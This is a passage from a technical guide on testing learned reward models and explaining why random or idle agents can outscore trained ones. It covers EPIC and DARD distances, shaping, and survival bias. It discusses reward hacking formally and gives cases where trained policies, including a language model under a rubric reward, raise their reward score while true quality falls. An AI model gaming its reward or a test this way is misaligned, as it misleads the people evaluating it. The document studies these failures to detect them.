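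They measured error with a simplified form of EPIC distance, which compares predicted and true rewards through their correlation $\rho$:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A perfect match gives 0, no correlation gives 0.707 and a complete reversal gives 1. The monotonic baseline is again the elapsed-time score, which is $t/T$ for every recording, successful or not.

On an expert's recording without the random steps, this baseline would have an error of 0, because it equals the true reward. An aimless recording changes that. Suppose one success and one aimless recording have the same length, and the correlation covers both. The elapsed-time score has a variance of 1/12, the true reward has a variance of 5/48, and their covariance is 1/24, so

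$$\rho = \frac{1/24}{\sqrt{(1/12)(5/48)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.447, \qquad D \approx 0.526$$

The measured error was 0.540. Adding one aimless recording for each success is therefore enough to take the elapsed-time score from perfect to poor.

| Scorer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge | 0.322 |
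| Qwen3-14B as judge, with reasoning | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge, without reasoning | 0.424 |
| Elapsed time only | 0.540 |
| VLWM-critic | 0.738 |

On average, the prompted judges clearly beat the elapsed-time score, so their scores depended on what the agent did. In the science environment, however, Qwen3-14B without reasoning had an error of 0.542, slightly worse than the 0.508 for elapsed time. StateFactory, Shen and colleagues' method, uses a language model to list objects and their properties and then compares the list with the goal. VLWM-critic, a reward model trained on other data, did worse on average than a constant score would.

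Trained reward models were less accurate in unfamiliar environments. Shen and colleagues trained one model on each environment and tested it on the other four. The average error was 0.60, and in 16 of the 20 combinations the model did worse than the elapsed-time baseline. The model trained on shopping had an error of 0.707 on household chores, no better than a constant reward. A reward model that passes an empty-behaviour test on its training tasks therefore needs to be tested again on new tasks.

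These errors cover successful and aimless recordings together, so they don't show how much reward a judge gives to aimless behaviour. Developers who want to know that should also report the average score of the aimless recordings alone.

### A minimal set of tests

Most of these tests need only existing recordings or short pieces of text. Researchers should leave out tasks for which doing nothing is correct, because such tasks have let idle agents pass some agent benchmarks.

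| Kind of model | Empty behaviour to score | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader of whole videos | A motionless robot; random arm movements; an arm that stops just short of the object; a successful video with an unrelated instruction | The lowest grade, or close to it for the near miss |
| Progress model | The first frame repeated for the whole video; random arm movements; a success that the robot then undoes | A flat, low score for the first two; a clear drop for the third |
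| Comparison model | The same frame twice; two frames in both orders | No preference; opposite answers |
| Language judge | A blank reply; one stock sentence for every question; an answer to another question | A failing grade, or a loss to every competent answer whichever comes first |
| Language reward model | The same three replies | A lower score than competent answers to the same question |

Each model also needs a trivial baseline on the same data: elapsed time for a progress model, "always rising" for a comparison model, and the most favourable constant grade for a grader.

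Before training an agent on a progress model, researchers should check the total reward over an episode as well as individual frames. Rewarding the agent for its current progress at every step creates survival bias, so a robot that stands still for long enough can outscore one that finishes the task. Rewarding the change in progress fixes this, since the idle robot then gets a total of 0 and the one that finishes gets about 1. The fix fails if the model bases its progress estimate on elapsed time, because the idle robot's estimated progress then rises to 1 as well.

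A few videos are enough to find a major fault but not to rule one out. If none of 30 empty runs receives a passing score, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 10%.

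## Deciding what a high random score shows

A learned reward rarely gives the same numbers as the true reward, even when the two describe the same task. Some differences never change which policy ranks higher, but others can make a random agent score higher than an expert, so researchers need to rule those out before they blame the training data.

### Changes that keep the ranking

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step gives

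$$G_{R+c}(\pi) = G_R(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. The added term is the source of survival and termination bias, and it cannot affect the ranking if all episodes are equally long.

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. Over an episode, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves

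$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The start term $\Phi(s_0)$ has the same average for every policy, because the policy doesn't affect the starting state. The end term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded. If the episode ends, this term remains and depends on the final state the policy reached.

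The table shows each change applied to the three-square task with $\gamma = 0.9$. The shaping potential is –2 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

| Policy | True reward | Doubled | 0.12 added per move | Shaped, episode ends at the goal | Shaped, goal is an absorbing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.13 | –0.72 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.14 | –0.61 | 0.76 |
| Pacing | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

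Adding any constant above 1/9 reverses the whole ranking, and so does shaping when the episode ends at the goal. If the goal is instead an absorbing state where shaping continues, the agent receives 0.2 per step there. For the expert, those rewards are worth 1.62, which exactly cancels the end term.

Equal episode lengths do not remove the end term, because two policies can still finish in different states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 13% of the final potential remains after 200 steps and almost none after 1,000. An undiscounted sum of rewards keeps all of it.

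Anyone scoring agents with AIRL should therefore use its reward term without the shaping term. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that an unknown constant remains even then. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) centred and rescaled AIRL's rewards during training, reasoning that this would not change the best policy. That is true only if all episodes are the same length, and episode lengths can differ in Enduro, one of their two games.

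### Random above a weak agent, and random above the expert

A random agent can outscore a mediocre one under a learned reward even when that reward has the right optimum. Suppose there are three doors with prizes of 3, 2 and 0. An agent that always picks the second door earns 2, while one that picks at random averages 1.67. A learned reward of 3, 1 and 0 ranks the doors correctly, and an agent trained on it would choose the best one. But under this reward, the agent that always picks the second door scores 1 and the random agent averages 1.33.

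The true reward can produce the same result. If the prizes really are 3, 1 and 0, choosing at random earns more on average than always taking the middle prize. Researchers should therefore compare the two policies' true returns, or ask people to compare the policies, before they suspect the learned reward.

A random agent that scores higher than the expert is stronger evidence. No policy can outscore an optimal policy under the same reward, so a higher random score proves that the expert is not optimal under the learned reward, provided that the scores are computed with the discount, time limit and starting states for which the expert was optimal.

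A random agent can outscore an expert even under a correct reward if the scoring ignores discounting or the two start in different states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an expert who can have 12 points at once or 1 point per step for 100 steps should take the 12, because the other option is worth only about 10. If researchers then add up rewards without discounting, the expert scores 12 and an agent that took the other option scores 100. A random agent can also win by starting next to the goal.

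The expert must also be optimal under the true reward, not just nearly optimal. Suppose the prizes are 3, 2.9 and 0, the expert always takes the 2.9, and the learned rewards are 3, 0 and 0. Under the learned reward, the random agent averages 1 and the expert scores 0, although training on this reward would produce the best behaviour. This can also happen if two doors tie for best and the learned reward is high only for the one the expert didn't choose.

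### Experts who act partly at random

The bonus for unpredictability in maximum entropy methods complicates this argument. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, write the bonus as the policy's entropy $H$, added up over the episode with discounting. If the expert maximises the return plus this bonus, then

$$G(\pi_E) + H(\pi_E) \ge G(\pi_{\text{random}}) + H(\pi_{\text{random}})$$

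Uniformly random actions have the highest possible entropy at every step. If all episodes are equally long, $H(\pi_{\text{random}})$ is therefore at least as large as $H(\pi_E)$. The expert's return must then be at least as high as the random policy's, so the earlier conclusion still holds.

It can fail when episode lengths differ. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between stopping, for a reward of 0, and continuing, for a reward of –0.3, with no discounting. The maximum entropy expert continues with probability $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%, because each further choice earns another entropy bonus. Its average return is –0.86. A random agent stops sooner and averages –0.30, so it outranks the expert even under the correct reward.

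Chirra and colleagues also prove a stronger result for tasks that never end and have discrete states and actions. If two rewards produce the same maximum entropy policy, they rank all policies in the same order. The reason is that such a policy reveals the reward up to shaping:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $V$ is the best achievable return plus bonus from a state. The behaviour determines the first term, and the other two together form a shaping term. So forest rangers who patrol partly at random to hide where the animals are could still reveal the order of their preferences to a poacher who observes them enough.

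Under these assumptions, a method that ranks even a random agent and a mediocre one in the wrong order has not recovered the reward. But the result requires exact action probabilities in every state, which a limited set of human recordings does not provide.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the random agent comes last, as it should. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when improving a policy under one reward can make it worse under another. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

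$$G_R(\pi) < G_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad G_{\hat R}(\pi) > G_{\hat R}(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that ignores the kitchen never contradicts the true reward. A reward that counts only the attic contradicts it, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Small changes in value can also matter. Counting all three rooms equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but equal values rank it lower.

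These examples involve a fixed list of cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can choose actions at random, two rewards always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when the comparison is limited to nearly optimal policies.

The three-door example shows why. Flipping a coin between the best and worst doors earns 1.5 on average, which is less than the middle door's true prize of 2 but more than its learned reward of 1. To rule out every such reversal, the middle door's learned reward has to fall at exactly the same relative position between the other two as its true prize does.

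They also prove that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some reward differs from the true one yet never ranks two of those policies in the opposite order. A finite set of reference policies therefore cannot certify a reward. For example, the learned reward ranked the four Beam Rider checkpoints perfectly, but it would misrank a mixture of two of them. Playing checkpoint D in 67% of episodes and checkpoint A in the rest would average 1,892 points, more than checkpoint C's 1,829, but the mixture's learned return would be 44.2, below C's 45.5.

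That reversal is too small to be a concern, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A hackable pair of rewards has a reversal somewhere, but training may never reach it.

A reward can correctly rank an untrained policy below a trained one and still become misleading later in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions, with a rubric (a list of criteria for grading answers) as its reward and a separate "gold" evaluation to check the results. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. At step 240, the rubric would have passed a test that compared the trained model with the untrained one, so researchers need to repeat the test with policies from later in training.

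### Comparing rewards step by step

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. The full EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are drawn independently. If $R$ consists only of shaping and $m$ is the average of the potential $\Phi$, the four terms are $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, $\gamma^2 m-\gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s)-\gamma m$ and $\gamma m-\gamma^2 m$, which add up to zero. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two processed rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

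An EPIC distance of 0 guarantees that two rewards have the same best policies only if episodes never end. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its EPIC distance, so the three-square reward with 0.12 added per move has a distance of 0 from the true reward, even though it reverses the ranking in the table above. For the same reason, EPIC would not detect the part of the idle Beam Rider agent's advantage that came from a constant.

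Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much true return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward:

$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

$\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi^*$ are the best policies under the true and learned rewards, and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward size of 1, $K = 13$ and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 208. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, no policy can lose more than 200 anyway, so the limit provides no guarantee even at this small distance.

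Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal to show how much the choice of coverage matters. They included a deliberately faulty reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
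|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | –5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | –5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | –27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | –30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored –5.2. Mirage looks like the best of the four rewards with random or expert coverage alone, but training on it gave the worst result. The random policy rarely reaches the faulty spot, and the expert's route doesn't pass through it. A mixture of the two policies reaches it because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones take it off the route. Scoring only a random agent and an expert would miss the fault for the same reason, so the reference policies should include an expert with random actions mixed in.

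EPIC pairs states that could never follow each other, such as a robot on opposite sides of a room. A learned reward has no training data for such jumps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to choose plausible next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

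Here $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, EPIC with random coverage gave a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a preference-based reward and 0.182 for a regression-based one. Agents trained on these rewards scored 32.8 and 82.3 respectively, so EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. The two metrics disagreed in the same way with expert coverage.

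DARD needs an accurate model of the environment and assumes the environment will not change. Its distances are comparable only when they are computed with the same coverage distribution. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable for tasks in which neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. Like EPIC, DARD ignores constants added to the reward.

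### Published cases of untrained agents coming out ahead

Trained agents seldom do worse than random ones in well-tuned benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues tested four methods on five tasks with the imitation library, and no average fell below the random policy's. Freire and colleagues used mostly default settings and found several failures. They explained the EarlyTerm results by running tasks with opposite signs, and they also had a good explanation for the InitShift task.

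In InitShift, the agent makes a series of left or right choices. The expert starts at the beginning and always goes right, while the learner starts one step down the left branch, where left earns 1 and right earns –1. Methods that learned a reward for state–action pairs tended to reward going right, so their agents did worse than the random average of 0. Methods whose reward depended only on the state scored closer to random. The two versions of AIRL share the same code and differ only in whether the reward depends on the action, which makes the explanation convincing.

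Tucker and colleagues found that their basic version of AIRL never beat random play in Atari games, and in Enduro both scored zero. They suspected that the discriminator was memorising its small training set, which held only 1,024 steps of the agent's play per update. Adding play from earlier versions of the agent raised the Enduro score above zero, though it stayed far below the expert's 400 or more. The change also gave the agent more training between discriminator updates, so the larger dataset may not explain all of the improvement.

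Other explanations remain conjectures. *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality* (2025) trained agents to choose code transformations and penalized them for any that a checker predicted would be illegal. The agent with a random checker earned more training reward than the one with a learned checker, and about as much as the one with an exact checker. The paper suggests that the random checker sometimes let through profitable illegal transformations, while the learned one rejected valid ones. It also cautions that the training rewards are not comparable, because the checker affects them.

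In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents in some games never got beyond random scores without demonstrations. This may be because random play in these games never reaches anything worth preferring, but demonstrations helped both the policy and the reward, so the result doesn't show which of the two was holding the agents back. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on the finished reward also did much worse than agents that had trained while the reward was still changing. It remains open whether this has the same cause as the Half Cheetah failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

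*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models on ratings from two judges, one specially trained to judge and one used off the shelf. The trained judge's model did better at first, peaking at 802.8 on a common reference rating, against 542.3 for the other model. By step 460, it had dropped to 501.5, while the other model was still at 542.3. Between steps 320 and 460, the trained judge's own rating of its model rose from 1,808.3 to 1,971.5. The paper does not identify a mechanism for this divergence.

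The table lists the experiments that would settle the open cases. It includes flow-merge-random, the D4RL traffic task in which a random policy beat agents trained on zero rewards.

| Case | Nearest known cause | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro, AIRL at zero | Discriminator memorises its data | Enlarge the dataset but keep the number of agent updates fixed |
| Code transformations | Each agent has a different reward | Rescore all three agents' choices with the exact checker |
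| Half Cheetah, relearning failure | Too few clumsy clips | Change the mix of clips but keep the sampler's training fixed |
| Atari, stuck at random | Random play finds nothing to compare | Show demonstrations to the reward network but not to the policy |
| Atari, retraining failure | High rewards for unfamiliar behaviour | Have people compare the new agent's clips, then retrain the reward |
| Language judge overtaken | The same | Add answers from steps 320 and 460 to the judge's training, then continue from step 320 |
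| flow-merge-random | The clone may output an average action, unlike a random policy | Sample the clone's actions instead |

In the Atari and language cases, length also remains a possible contributor until someone controls for it.

### An order for the diagnosis

The checks below start with the ones that take the least work. A fault that an early check would catch can also make the later checks misleading. Several causes can act together, so researchers should repeat the comparison after each fix.

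| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Intervention that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An unfair comparison | Different discounts, time limits or starting states | Rerun both agents under the same conditions; the advantage disappears |
| Episode length | A constant reward gives the same ranking | Make all episodes equally long; the ranking changes |
| The end term from shaping | The ranking depends on when the episode stops | Remove the shaping term or add an absorbing state; the ranking changes |
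| A weak training algorithm | The frozen reward ranks the reference policies correctly, but agents trained on it fail | Train the same algorithm on the true reward; it still fails |
| Poor coverage | The random agent's best-paid steps are unlike the training data | Add labelled examples of that behaviour and retrain; its score falls |
| A misleading visual cue | A saliency map highlights something irrelevant | Edit only that cue; the reward changes |
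| Too little information | Rewards that fit the data equally well disagree about the two agents | Collect comparisons between those agents; the rewards agree |

Before interpreting a high random score, researchers should check that the difference between the random and trained agents is more than noise, and that the trained agent earns more true reward or human judges prefer it.

When there is no true reward for the fourth check, researchers can give the algorithm a simple hand-written reward, such as one for moving to a fixed point. Success on an easy goal does not prove the algorithm could handle the real task, but failure would be informative.

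### A case worked through

In a task called Parabola, the agent has to follow a parabola $Ax^2 + Bx + C$, with each coefficient drawn between –1 and 1. At each of 20 steps, it moves 0.05 to the right, chooses how far to move up or down, and is penalized by the square of its vertical error. Freire and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues' original implementation of AIRL did worse than a random policy on this task, while another implementation nearly matched the expert. Freire and colleagues did not explain the difference.

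The comparison between the two programs looks fair, because both trained for 500,000 steps with 15 seeds and the scores are true returns. The random baseline needs care, though. The agent can move any distance, and no uniform distribution covers all real numbers, so the random score depends on how widely the actions spread. If they average zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the random policy loses about

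$$\sigma^2(1 + 2 + \dots + 20) + 3.9 = 210\,\sigma^2 + 3.9$$

The 3.9 is the loss of an agent that never moves up or down. With $\sigma = 1$, the random policy scores about –214, and this idle agent gets a normalised score of 98%. An agent that drifts by the same distance $b$ at every step loses $2{,}870\,b^2 + 3.9$, which is worse than random once $b$ exceeds 0.27. A modest bias in its movements could therefore have put the AIRL agent below random, even if its reward was not inverted.

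Episode length does not explain the high random score, because every episode lasts 20 steps. Shaping still could, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the shaping term at the end of the episode keeps 82% of its size after 20 steps. Training the agent on the reward term alone would test whether shaping is the cause.

The next experiment is to train the algorithm in the original AIRL code on the true reward. A standard reinforcement learning program came close to the expert in most of Freire and colleagues' runs, but it came from a different library, so its success does not show that the AIRL code's algorithm works. If that algorithm succeeds with the true reward, the learned reward becomes the more likely problem.

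Researchers could then freeze the learned reward and use it to score the expert, an idle agent, a random agent and one that drifts by 0.3 per step. If the drifting agent scores higher than the expert, they should add examples of drifting to the discriminator's training data and retrain it. They could also change the curve's coefficients while keeping the agent's path the same. If the reward barely changes, it does not compare the path with the curve. The original code did better than the other implementation on a navigation task, so whatever goes wrong on Parabola does not make it fail on every task.
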